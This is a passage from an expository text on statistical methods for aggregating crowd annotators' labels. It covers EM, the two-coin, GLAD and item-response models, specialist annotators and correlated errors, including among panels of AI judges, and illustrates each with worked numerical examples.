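In practice, starting EM from the spectral estimate gains little over starting it from majority vote. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 annotators, each labelling about a fifth of 1,000 items. They drew each annotator's accuracies on true yeses and true noes separately from between 0.3 and 0.9. Majority vote alone was wrong on 18.85 percent of items, EM started from majority vote on 7.65 percent, and EM with the spectral start on 7.64 percent. On the textual entailment data, both versions of EM had an error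 rate of 7.1 percent, against 10.3 percent for majority vote. The message-passing algorithm did well in the simulation, with an error rate of 8.3 percent, but got 39.8 percent of the entailment pairs wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that real data do not meet its idealised assumptions. Its theory assumes that a project hands out equal-sized batches at random, whereas people on Mechanical Turk usually choose how much to do.

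### How much data is enough

Any of these methods can do worse than majority vote if the labels are too few to show who is reliable. For message passing, Karger and colleagues found a threshold,

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1,

where ℓ is the number of labels per item, r the number of labels per annotator, and q the crowd's average of (2p − 1)². Below the threshold each extra round increases the error, and majority vote is the better choice. They saw similar behaviour in EM. If q is 0.3 and ℓ equals r, the threshold is at 4.3, and in their simulation message passing overtook majority vote at five labels. They also asked 28 Mechanical Turk workers to judge which of two colours was closer to a third. For that crowd q was about 0.175, which put the threshold at about five labels per item, but message passing overtook majority vote only at about eight.

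Above the threshold, and when each annotator labels enough items, message passing needs a number of labels per item that grows as 1/q, as described earlier. For the worst crowds of the same quality, majority vote needs a number that grows at least as fast as 1/q². Message passing loses this advantage when annotators label only a few items each, because so few labels provide little information about any one annotator.

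Whether the labels determine the annotators' skills also depends on which annotators share items. Ma and colleagues draw a graph in which each annotator is a point and a line joins any two who share many items (infinitely many, in their theorem). They prove that the labels determine the skills only if the graph is connected and contains an odd cycle, a closed loop through an odd number of annotators. They assume nothing about the true answers and allow any mix of skills with a positive sum, a condition that excludes the mirror image.

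The smallest odd cycle is a triangle, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Now suppose that four annotators form a square: Ana shares items with Ben, Ben with Chloe, Chloe with Dev, and Dev with Ana, but Ana and Chloe have none in common and neither do Ben and Dev. All four pairs agree 62 percent of the time, so every product of skills is 0.24. The following crowds all fit:

| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
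|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Multiplying Ana's and Chloe's skills by any number and dividing Ben's and Dev's by the same number leaves all four products unchanged. The same rescaling works on any graph without an odd cycle. A project creates such a graph if it sends each item to one member of staff and one contractor. The project then cannot tell from the agreement rates whether the staff or the contractors are more accurate, no matter how many items they label. Having two members of staff label some of the same items can fix this by creating an odd cycle.

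The trick fails in an odd cycle because the same person's skill would have to be both multiplied and divided. The researcher can combine the products around the loop to get one annotator's skill, as in the three-annotator formula, and then follow the lines outwards, dividing each product by the skill already known. If Ana's skill is 0.8 and the product for Ana and Eva is 0.4, Eva's skill is 0.5. The path can't go through a guesser, because her products are all zero.

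The graph must be connected because two groups of annotators with no shared items have separate mirror images. Reversing every answer from a smaller group could still leave the overall sum of skills positive if the other group is large and accurate.

With limited data the observed products are noisy, so Ma and colleagues look for the skills that best fit all of them together, weighting each pair by the number of items it shares. In a simulation where good annotators had done most of the work, this weighting produced an error rate of 9 percent, compared with 17 percent when every pair had the same weight. They also limit each estimated skill to at most 1 − 1/√N, where N is the number of items the person labelled. Even someone who agreed with everyone can therefore have an estimated accuracy of at most 0.75 with four labels, or 0.95 with 100. On the entailment data the method's error rate was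 7.0 percent, almost the same as EM's. It had a clearer advantage in simulations where 11 annotators formed a star with a single triangle. The method of Zhang and colleagues did much worse on that pattern than when everyone shared items.

### Finding a few experts among guessers

Gao and Zhou prove that EM can reach the exponential error rates described for known accuracies if it starts well. They base the starting estimates on how often each annotator says yes. If 20 percent of items are true yeses, someone with an accuracy of 0.9 says yes to 26 percent of them, someone with an accuracy of 0.7 to 38 percent, and a guesser to 50 percent. A researcher who knows the prevalence can therefore calculate the accuracies, and Gao and Zhou estimate the prevalence from how the vote shares vary between items. This method fails when half the items are true yeses, because then everyone says yes half the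 time. It also relies heavily on symmetric errors, since an accurate annotator with a habit of saying yes would look like a guesser.

From this start, and with estimates kept away from 0 and 1, the share of wrong answers with n annotators very probably stays within the earlier bound, exp(−c n max(ν̄, D)), with c = ½. Here D is calculated with accuracies capped at 1 − λ. The bound holds from the first round onwards. The estimated accuracies also become as precise as they would be with an answer key, because a large crowd's combined answers are nearly all correct and can serve as the key. This removes the penalty seen in the three-annotator example.

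The theorem requires much more data than most projects have. Every annotator must label every item, and the number of items must be at least n² times the logarithm of that number, where n is the number of annotators. With 40 annotators, each must label more than 15,000 items, whereas the average annotator in the entailment data labelled 49. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and EM did well with far fewer labels in simulations by Zhang and colleagues.

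The strongest case for estimating annotators' accuracies comes from a growing crowd of perfect experts and guessers. If nᵈ of the n annotators are experts, majority vote fails when d is below one half, but EM's error still shrinks like exp(−C nᵈ) for some constant C, as long as the theorem's other conditions hold.

Researchers can estimate annotators' accuracy without an answer key by measuring how often they agree with each other. In the earlier example of 10 experts among 10,000 annotators, there are about 50 million pairs, and only the 45 pairs of experts are certain to always agree. If everyone labels 40 items, the chance that even one other pair agrees on all of them by luck is about 1 in 22,000. The researcher could therefore identify the experts by finding the annotators who agree on every item.

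Karger and colleagues use the same idea in a scheme that gives a batch of items to one annotator after another until two agree on the whole batch. It works only if some annotators are perfect. Otherwise even good annotators almost never agree on every item in a long batch, and the scheme's error rate approaches one half. EM doesn't need perfect annotators, because it estimates how accurate each one is.

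The choice of starting point matters most in this kind of crowd. Gao and Zhou's guarantee covers their own starting point and any other whose initial answers are accurate enough. When d is below one half, a majority vote is close to random, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee also assumes the one-coin model is correct.

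## Errors that depend on the question

An annotator who flags a message only when she is sure it's harmful will miss many harmful messages but rarely flag a harmless one. A single accuracy figure can't describe her errors, because it averages two very different error rates. Experts differ in the same way. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) discuss five dentists who each judged the same set of about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. Some reported decay far more often than others, which suggests that each had a personal bias towards yes or no.

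### Two accuracies per annotator

The two-coin model drops assumption 1, that errors are symmetric. It is the yes/no case of Dawid and Skene's model. Its name comes from *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010), which describes an annotator as flipping one biased coin when the true answer is yes and another when it is no. Annotator j reports the truth with probability sⱼ (her sensitivity) when the true answer is yes and tⱼ (her specificity) when it is no.

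A yes from annotator j has probability sⱼ when the true answer is yes and 1 − tⱼ when it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by sⱼ/(1 − tⱼ). A no has probabilities 1 − sⱼ and tⱼ, so it multiplies the odds by (1 − sⱼ)/tⱼ. In logarithms, a yes adds

log [sⱼ / (1 − tⱼ)]

to the total, and a no subtracts

log [tⱼ / (1 − sⱼ)].

The two weights are equal when sⱼ = tⱼ, which is the one-coin model.

Suppose that 5 percent of an AI system's outputs are harmful, and that every annotator has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. A yes multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6/0.05 = 12, while a no multiplies them by 0.4/0.95 = 0.42, so it takes almost three noes to cancel one yes. A yes is stronger evidence because annotators say yes to only 5 percent of the harmless outputs but say no to 40 percent of the harmful ones.

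Three annotators now answer yes, yes and no. The prior odds of harm are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are

(1/19) × 12 × 12 × 0.42 ≈ 3.2,

a probability of 0.76.

A one-coin model would describe these annotators by their overall accuracy, which is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9325. Each vote then multiplies or divides the odds of harm by 13.8. The no cancels one yes, leaving one yes to weigh against the prior. With the true prior, the probability of harm is 0.42, so the model infers no harm, which is wrong more often than not. With an even prior, the probability is 0.93, which gives the more likely answer but overstates its probability.

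| Votes for "harmful" | Two-coin model | One-coin model, true prior | One-coin model, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

Giving the one-coin model the correct prevalence makes its answers worse. It then flags an output only when all three annotators do, and finds 22 percent of the harmful outputs, compared with 65 percent for the two-coin model. The two-coin model's overall error rate is 2.4 percent, against 3.9 percent for the one-coin model with the correct prevalence and 5 percent for a rule that calls everything harmless.

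The probabilities matter even where the answers agree. Raykar and colleagues note that a project can move the cutoff away from one half to reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful output is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the project should flag anything with a probability of harm above 1/11, or about 0.09. One vote in three is then enough to flag an output under the two-coin model, but not under either version of the one-coin model.

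With more annotators, the rule moves further from a majority vote. Raykar and colleagues show that changing one annotator's label from no to yes always adds log [sⱼ/(1 − sⱼ)] + log [tⱼ/(1 − tⱼ)] to the total. If all annotators have the same sⱼ and tⱼ, the rule therefore compares the number of yeses with a threshold, which may be well below half the number of annotators. With eleven of these annotators, the threshold is four yeses, at which the probability of harm is 72 percent. A majority vote finds 75 percent of the harmful outputs, while the threshold of four finds 97 percent and wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the harmless ones.

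To estimate the two accuracies without an answer key, EM needs only a different M-step. If μᵢ is the current probability that the answer to item i is yes, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, annotator j's estimated sensitivity is

sⱼ = Σᵢ μᵢ yᵢⱼ / Σᵢ μᵢ,

with the sums running over the items she labelled. The formula for specificity is the same with 1 − μᵢ and 1 − yᵢⱼ in place of μᵢ and yᵢⱼ.

When one answer is rare, there is little data for estimating an annotator's accuracy on it. An annotator who labels 100 outputs will see about five harmful ones, so even with an answer key, the standard error would be 22 percentage points for her sensitivity, compared with 2 points for her specificity. If she caught all five, her estimated sensitivity would be 1, and the model would then treat a single no from her as proof that an output is harmless. Raykar and colleagues guard against this with a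 prior on each accuracy, which works like an imaginary earlier record. A prior worth six hits and four misses would change her estimate from 5 out of 5 to 11 out of 15, or 0.73.

Some models also replace the single prevalence with a classifier that uses an item's measurable features to predict how likely a yes is before anyone votes. The classifier and the annotators' accuracies are fitted together, and each improves the other. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* belongs to a line of work that extends this idea. Some versions also treat sensitivity and specificity as uncertain.

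Han and colleagues recommend a single accuracy per annotator for questions where neither answer is naturally the "yes", such as which of two consumer brands the annotator prefers.

### Annotators who answer without looking

An annotator who never reads the items says yes equally often whatever the true answer is, so sⱼ = 1 − tⱼ. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define a spammer as any annotator for whom this equation holds. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.6 meets this definition, because she says yes to 40 percent of items whether the true answer is yes or no. As before, such labels leave the odds unchanged.

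Accuracy is a poor way to find such people, because it depends on the prevalence. In the harm example, an annotator who clicks no on every output has an accuracy of 0.95, higher than the 0.9325 of the annotators who read them. The one-coin model would give her vote a weight of 2.94 and theirs a weight of 2.63.

Raykar and Yu propose the score (sⱼ + tⱼ − 1)² instead. It is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator, and it does not depend on the prevalence. The careful annotators in the harm example score 0.30. When errors are symmetric, the score reduces to (2pⱼ − 1)², the quantity whose average determines how fast a one-coin crowd's error falls. In a simulation with ten good annotators, ten spammers and ten people who tended to invert their answers, all ten spammers ranked last. Many real annotators label only a few items, so Raykar and Yu rank people by the lower end of a confidence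 interval for the score.

The inverters scored well because their labels are informative once reversed. For an inverter, sⱼ + tⱼ is below 1. The two-coin model also has a mirror image, in which each sensitivity becomes 1 − tⱼ and each specificity becomes 1 − sⱼ. Han and colleagues exclude it by requiring sⱼ + tⱼ > 1 for every annotator. This condition is stronger than requiring annotators to be better than chance on average, and they advise against using it when a crowd mixes cooperative people with inverters.

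### Items that are harder than others

The two-coin model still assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on every item with the same true answer. Raykar and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but "not entirely true" of radiologists, and note that nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

Ignoring difficulty distorts the results even when annotators are all equally good. Suppose everyone is right 90 percent of the time on easy items and 60 percent on hard ones, and half the items are easy and half are hard. The pooled accuracy is 0.75, so when three annotators split two to one, the one-coin model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.75. The correct probability is 0.68, because split votes are more common on hard items.

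Errors that depend on the question also distort estimates based on agreement. If annotators are right 90 percent of the time on half the items and guess on the other half, their overall accuracy is 0.70. The product of two annotators' skills is 0.64 on the items they understand and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.32. The three-annotator formula turns that into a skill of √0.32 ≈ 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.78. It overestimates every annotator's accuracy because they tend to be right on the same items.

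Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues dealt with difficulty directly in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. Their model is called GLAD (for labels, abilities and difficulties), and in it the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼeᵢ)).

Here aⱼ is the annotator's ability, which can be any number. It is positive for someone who tends to be right, zero for someone who guesses at random, and negative for someone who tends to be wrong. The item's easiness, eᵢ, is always positive, and 1/eᵢ is its difficulty.

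| Ability | Easiness 3 | Easiness 1 | Easiness 0.3 | Easiness near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The log-odds of a correct label are aⱼeᵢ, which is also the weight of annotator j's vote on item i. Easiness multiplies every annotator's weight on an item by the same factor. For given abilities and an even prior, it therefore changes how confident the researcher should be in the answer, but not which answer is more probable. Easiness can still affect the answers through the ability estimates, because a mistake on a hard item lowers an annotator's estimated ability less than the same mistake on an easy one.

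A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Half of 1,000 images were easy, and everyone labelled those correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95 percent of the time and bad ones 54 percent. GLAD got 4.5 percent of the images wrong, a model with abilities but no difficulties 8.4 percent, and majority vote 11.2 percent. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but the results fit only the reverse. With 48 good annotators out of 50, majority vote would almost never be wrong. With two, it would be wrong on about 10 percent of the images.)

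The easy images made the bad annotators look competent. Over all images, the bad annotators have an accuracy of 0.77 and the good ones 0.975, which gives one-coin weights of 1.2 and 3.7. The vote is in doubt only on the hard images, where the right weights are 0.16 and 2.9. A model that pools the two kinds of image therefore gives a good annotator's vote three times the weight of a bad annotator's, when the ratio on the hard images should be eighteen.

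Results on real labels are mixed. Whitehill and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles, which differ in a muscle around the eyes. GLAD agreed with expert coders on 78.1 percent of 160 images, compared with 71.9 percent for majority vote. Answering "social" every time would have scored 64 percent. Welinder and colleagues, however, found that GLAD was right on only 60.4 percent of the 240 photographs of ducks, geese and grebes, compared with 68.3 percent for majority vote. Only 100 of the photographs showed a duck, so answering no every time would have scored 58 percent.

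One likely reason is that GLAD has no term for bias, so its errors are symmetric, like those of the one-coin model. In simulations by Welinder and colleagues, GLAD did worse than majority vote when annotators differed widely in how readily they said yes.

### Difficulty as a hurdle

Han and colleagues combine the two-coin model with item-response theory, which test designers developed to measure examinees' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In their fullest model,

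P(correct) = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) / (1 + exp(−cᵢ(aⱼ − dᵢ))).

Each annotator has two abilities. The formula uses one when the true answer is yes and the other when it is no, and each is the log-odds of a correct label on an item of zero difficulty. The other three parameters belong to the item:

- Difficulty, dᵢ, is subtracted from ability. When the two are equal and gᵢ is zero, the annotator has an even chance of being right.
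- Discrimination, cᵢ, controls how sharply the item separates able annotators from less able ones. If dᵢ is 2 and gᵢ is zero, annotators with abilities 1 and 3 are right 27 and 73 percent of the time when cᵢ is 1, but 5 and 95 percent of the time when cᵢ is 3.
- Guessability, gᵢ, is the chance of getting the item right by guessing, so accuracy on that item never falls below it.

Exam designers prefer questions that discriminate sharply. Han and colleagues expect many items in ordinary labelling projects to discriminate poorly, because nobody wrote the sentences or took the photographs to test annotators.

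Fixing some of the parameters gives simpler models. Setting gᵢ and dᵢ to zero and cᵢ to 1 leaves only the two abilities, which is the two-coin model. Han and colleagues fitted 18 such variants, and adding difficulty brought the predicted spread of votes closer to the real one. On the entailment dataset, however, the full model has 2,400 item parameters and 328 abilities, with only about three labels per parameter. Han and colleagues therefore give every parameter a prior that keeps it within a plausible range.

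### Can most people be wrong about an item?

In GLAD, making an item harder moves every annotator's accuracy towards one half, but an annotator with positive ability is never more likely to be wrong than right. If most of a crowd of such annotators mislabel an item, under GLAD this can only be due to chance. Chance errors average out as votes are added, so GLAD implies that a large enough crowd of these annotators will get every item right.

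Because the item-response formula subtracts difficulty from ability, accuracy can fall below 50 percent on hard items. Without guessing, an annotator with ability 2 is right 88 percent of the time on an item of difficulty 0, 50 percent at difficulty 2 and 12 percent at difficulty 4. Her accuracy approaches zero as difficulty increases. A guessability of one half would keep accuracy from falling below 50 percent, as in GLAD, but a lower value still allows for items that most people get wrong.

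A model that allows such items may still be unable to recognise them from the votes alone. Suppose that ten annotators with ability 2 label an item and eight say yes. If the true answer is yes, a difficulty of 0.6 gives each annotator a probability of 0.8 of being right. If the true answer is no, a difficulty of 3.4 gives each a probability of 0.8 of being wrong, which fits the votes equally well. The choice then depends on the prior for difficulty. Han and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, under which a difficulty of 0.6 is about 250 times as probable as 3.4. If yes and no are equally likely before the votes are seen, the model therefore favours the majority answer.

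It can side with a minority if the dissenters have a much better record on other items, but so can the one-coin model. When an item misleads nearly everyone, including good annotators, no such minority exists.

### Different people know different things

Difficulty models rank annotators in the same order whatever the topic. If Ana has more ability than Ben, GLAD makes her more accurate than him on every item, and Han and colleagues' model does the same among items with the same true answer. Such a ranking doesn't fit someone who knows baseball but not football.

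Welinder and colleagues drop the single ranking by treating each image as a point in a space of visual attributes. For ducks, one direction in the space might separate ducks from geese and another ducks from grebes. An annotator perceives a blurred version of the point, weighs its attributes in her own way and says yes if the total exceeds her personal threshold. In symbols,

P(yes) = Φ((wⱼ · xᵢ − τⱼ) / σⱼ),

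where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, xᵢ is the image's position, wⱼ holds her weights on the attributes, τⱼ is her threshold and σⱼ is the amount of blur. The model thus separates three things that a single accuracy mixes together: what an annotator looks at (wⱼ), how readily she says yes (τⱼ) and how carefully she looks (σⱼ).

An image is hard when it lies near the boundary between the two true answers. Welinder and colleagues checked this on 180 pictures of ellipses, asking whether each was more vertical than horizontal, which is impossible to answer at 45 degrees. The difficulty the model inferred from yes/no labels agreed closely with the actual angle. The model also allows for confident mistakes, because an annotator whose threshold is far from the true boundary will consistently mislabel the images in between.

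In another experiment, the researchers created the differences in skill themselves. Annotators sorted 200 artificial creatures called greebles into two classes, which differed in both height and colour. Some had learned to tell the classes apart by height and others by colour. The model recovered these two groups of annotators from the labels alone. A third, smaller group had misread an ambiguous instruction and inverted their answers, and the model flipped those answers back. Neither attribute was enough on its own. Because the classes overlapped, a perfect judge of height alone would be right 89 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a judge who used both attributes. Combining labels from the two groups can therefore be more accurate than using only the better group's labels.

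This model labeled 75.4 percent of the waterbird photographs correctly, 7 percentage points more than majority vote. It needs more labels than simpler models because it estimates several numbers for every image and every annotator. *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010) has the same aim and lets an annotator's reliability vary with the data she is labeling.

A coarser approach sorts items and annotators into types. In *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, Kim, Lee and Chung (2021) assume that a label's accuracy depends only on the item's type and the annotator's type. In one of their experiments, people on Mechanical Turk answered questions about photographs of athletes from four sports, and individual annotators' accuracy varied widely from sport to sport.

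If the types are known, the best rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that depend on the type of item. Suppose there are four equally common types of annotator, each right 90 percent of the time on its own type of item and guessing on the rest. By the bound that Kim and colleagues derive, 44 labels from randomly chosen annotators are enough to reduce the error on an item to 1 percent. If a project could send each item only to the matching specialists, nine labels would be enough by the same bound.

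Usually nobody knows the annotators' types in advance, so Kim and colleagues group people by how often they agree. In this example two annotators of the same type agree on 58 percent of items and two of different types on 50 percent. The gap is small, but it is enough to sort people who have labelled many of the same items. They then work out which group to trust on each item. The model does not allow any accuracy below one half, so it can represent a group that guesses on a type of item but not one that is usually wrong about it, such as people who count grebes as ducks.

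### Weights learned on the wrong items

Gao and Zhou showed how badly the one-coin model can fail when annotators have specialised skills. In the example described earlier, which they credit to Nihar Shah, half the annotators know only a common type of item and the other half know only a rare type. Each annotator is 80 percent accurate on the type they know.

Their theorem concerns m items, of which about √m are of the rare type, and n annotators who label all of them. With probability at least 1 − exp(−n/200), majority vote errs on a share of items no larger than

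exp(−n/25).

One-coin EM, with probability at least 0.3, errs on a share of at least

m^(−1/2) / 8,

provided that m is large enough compared with n. Multiplying by m turns this share into √m/8 items, which is one eighth of the rare type. The number of annotators does not appear in it, so recruiting more of them does not help.

With a million items and 400 annotators, majority vote has at most about a 1 in 9 million chance of getting any given item wrong, so it has at least an 86 percent chance of getting every item right. EM has at least a 30 percent chance of getting 125 or more items wrong.

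The errors fall on the rare items because EM learns its weights almost entirely from the common ones. In a dataset of a million items, of which 1,000 are rare, the common-type specialists are right on 79.97 percent of all items and the rare-type specialists on 50.03 percent, so the correct one-coin weights are 1.38 and 0.0012. On a rare item, the 200 common-type specialists are guessing, and their votes typically favour one side by about 14 votes, which have a total weight of about 20. The rare-type specialists favour the right answer by about 120 votes, but these have a total weight of only 0.14. The guesses therefore decide the answer, and about half the rare items get the wrong label.

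The rare-type specialists may not even get their weight of 0.0012. Each one's true accuracy is 0.03 percentage points above 50%, but the standard error of her estimated accuracy is 0.05 points even with a million items and an answer key. More than a quarter of them would appear worse than chance, and the algorithm would count their votes in reverse.

The theorem applies to large crowds. In the earlier case with 22 annotators and 1 percent of items rare, the weighted vote made fewer errors overall, and majority vote overtakes it only with a little over 60 annotators. Few projects collect that many labels per item. But a project that checked only overall accuracy could see 99.5 percent and not notice that its answers on the rare items were wrong about half the time.

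The true overall accuracies would lead to the same weights, so EM isn't the cause of the problem. Kong, Mandal and colleagues (2023) make this point more generally in *A Provably Improved Algorithm for Crowdsourcing with Hard and Easy Tasks*. They consider two types of item, with a separate accuracy for each annotator on each type, and prove that the error of any single set of weights is limited by the type on which those weights do worst. In Gao and Zhou's crowd, the best single set gives everyone the same weight, which is majority vote. As the crowd grows, the error would fall about twice as fast with separate weights for each type, so a project would need only about half as many annotators.

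Kong and colleagues therefore sort the items before estimating anyone's accuracy. They measure how similar the votes are on each pair of items, allowing for the possibility that the true answers differ. Votes on easy items share a pattern because the same reliable people are right on all of them, which makes these items identifiable. They then run an ordinary one-coin algorithm on each group separately. The guarantee requires that the two types be equally common and that the crowd be better at one of them, so it does not cover Gao and Zhou's example, where one type is rare and the crowd is equally good at both.

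Grouping the annotators is also hard when a type is rare. If 1 percent of items are of the rare type, two rare-type specialists agree on 50.18 percent of all items. With 10,000 items in common, the standard error of that figure is half a percentage point, so the specialists can't be told apart from guessers. If the project knows which items are of the rare type, as one of Kim and colleagues' algorithms assumes, it can compare people on those 100 items alone. On those items the two specialists agree 68 percent of the time, with a standard error of about 5 points, while common-type specialists agree only half the time.

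## Errors that annotators share

Annotators can share errors in two ways. First, the labels of some annotators may be correlated because they copy from one another or had the same training, while the rest of the crowd still supplies independent evidence. This violates assumption 3, that errors are conditionally independent. Second, a feature of an item may mislead most annotators, as it did with the red-necked grebes, so that the majority is wrong. This also violates assumption 4, that annotators are better than chance, for that item, even if they do well on average.

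### The effective number of votes

Correlated labels carry less information than the same number of independent ones. A formula from survey sampling gives a rough measure of the loss. Suppose that n annotators have the same error rate, and let r be the average correlation between two annotators' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err on the same items. The share of annotators who get an item wrong varies from item to item, and its variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. An independent crowd with the same variance would have

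n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. If r is 0.2, 11 annotators are worth 3.7 independent ones and 101 are worth 4.8. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 5.

Copying is the extreme case. Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva are each right 75 percent of the time, but Chloe and Dev copy all their labels from Ben. Ben's label is always the majority, so majority vote is also right 75 percent of the time. Counting the three as a single voter leaves three independent votes, whose majority is right 84 percent of the time. The formula gives 2.3 effective votes, because three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the others 0. It measures variance, so it is only a loose guide to the majority's accuracy.

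Suppose five annotators are each 75 percent accurate, but three of them always give the same copied answer. A model that assumes independence will miscalculate the probability of yes, even if it has the correct accuracies. When all five say yes, it multiplies the odds of yes by 3 five times, which gives a probability of 99.6 percent from an even prior. The copied answer should count only once, so the correct calculation multiplies by 3 three times and gives 96.4 percent. When the three copiers say yes and the other two say no, the model gives 75 percent, but the correct probability is 25 percent.

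Estimating the accuracies from the labels makes the problem worse. When EM starts from the majority vote, Ben, Chloe and Dev match the provisional answer on every item, so their estimated accuracy is 1. Ana and Eva match it on 62.5 percent of items, so theirs is 0.625. All five are equally accurate, but the algorithm now ignores the labels from Ana and Eva, the only two people who could correct the copiers' mistakes.

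Panels of AI models show how strong such dependence can be, although they are not evidence about how people err. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Measured against the majority answer of 100 people, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and 70.7 percent for Dawid and Skene's algorithm. A majority vote of independent models with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

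Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A low correlation can also be misleading. The researchers altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with a common bias was wrong together on more items. Majority decisions became less reliable, yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

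### When the majority is wrong

Suppose each annotator is right 80 percent of the time on 90 percent of items, but only 30 percent of the time on the other 10 percent, which are misleading. Average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A one-coin model with that accuracy predicts that the majority of 11 annotators will be wrong on 3.4 percent of items. The majority is actually wrong on 10.3 percent of items, because it is wrong on 92.2 percent of the misleading ones and 1.2 percent of the others.

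The table compares this crowd with the earlier one whose members are right 90 percent of the time on the easy half of the items and 60 percent on the hard half. Both crowds have the same average accuracy.

| Annotators | Majority errors predicted by the one-coin model | Crowd with hard items | Crowd with misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 12.3% | 10.3% |
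| 21 | 0.6% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| 101 | below 0.001% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

With enough annotators, the majority will label the hard items correctly, but adding annotators also makes it more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones. The actual error rate therefore settles at 10 percent, while the predicted rate falls to zero. With 21 annotators, the actual rate is slightly below 10 percent because the majority still labels a few misleading items correctly by chance.

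These two crowds have the same effective number of votes, but with enough annotators, only one of them would get almost every label right. In both, the correlation between two annotators' errors is 0.12, so even an unlimited number of annotators is equivalent to only 8.3 independent votes.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence than the one-coin model implies. If 11 annotators all agree, the model with an even prior gives odds of about 177,000 to 1 that they are right. In the crowd with misleading items, about one in 40 unanimous answers is wrong.

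Volunteers on Galaxy Zoo 2, a website where the public classifies photographs of galaxies, made many of the same errors. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, studied 2.5 million labels from 46,000 volunteers on 91,000 galaxies. The volunteers chose between a smooth galaxy, a disk and an artifact, but artifacts made up only 0.03 percent of the data, so the question was nearly binary. The majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer on 23 percent of galaxies.

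When Kamar and colleagues increased the number of labels per galaxy from three to as many as 20, Dawid and Skene's algorithm became less accurate, as did three other models that did not use the galaxies' appearance. A model that treats every vote as independent evidence assigns a higher probability to a shared mistake as votes accumulate.

### What the labels cannot show

No analysis of the labels alone can distinguish a shared bias from the truth. In the example with misleading items, annotators say yes with probability 0.3 when the true answer to a misleading item is yes. If the true answer were no and annotators were right with probability 0.7, they would also say yes with probability 0.3. Reversing the true answers to all the misleading items and changing the accuracy on them from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore leaves the probability of every possible table of labels unchanged.

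This is the mirror image again, but it now affects only some of the items, so assumption 4 cannot rule it out. The average accuracy is 0.75 in one version and 0.79 in the other. A researcher could choose between them only by assuming that the majority is usually right on every kind of item, which is the assumption in doubt. The three-annotator formula, which assumes independence, estimates everyone's accuracy at 0.79, close to what it would be if the majority were right on the misleading items.

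Enough labels per item can, however, distinguish the crowd with hard items from the crowd with misleading ones. If 101 people label every item, the votes cluster around splits of 90 to 10 and 60 to 40 in the first crowd, and around 80 to 20 and 70 to 30 in the second. But with only three labels per item, and equal numbers of true yeses and noes among each kind of item, the two crowds produce identical data. In both, any two annotators agree on 67 percent of items, and all three on 50.5 percent. A researcher with three labels per item therefore can't tell whether buying more labels would reduce the error rate to zero or leave it at 10 percent.

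Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without knowing who has the disease. They call their noise models latent class models because the true answer is a class that nobody observes. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) shows exactly how, with three tests, the estimates follow from the associations between test results, and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" if conditional independence fails.

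Adding the dependence to the model may not solve the problem, as Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. If a model has the wrong form of dependence, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased. With few tests, the likelihood and other checks of fit may not reveal which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for assessing tests for schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Most labelling projects collect no more than ten labels per item.

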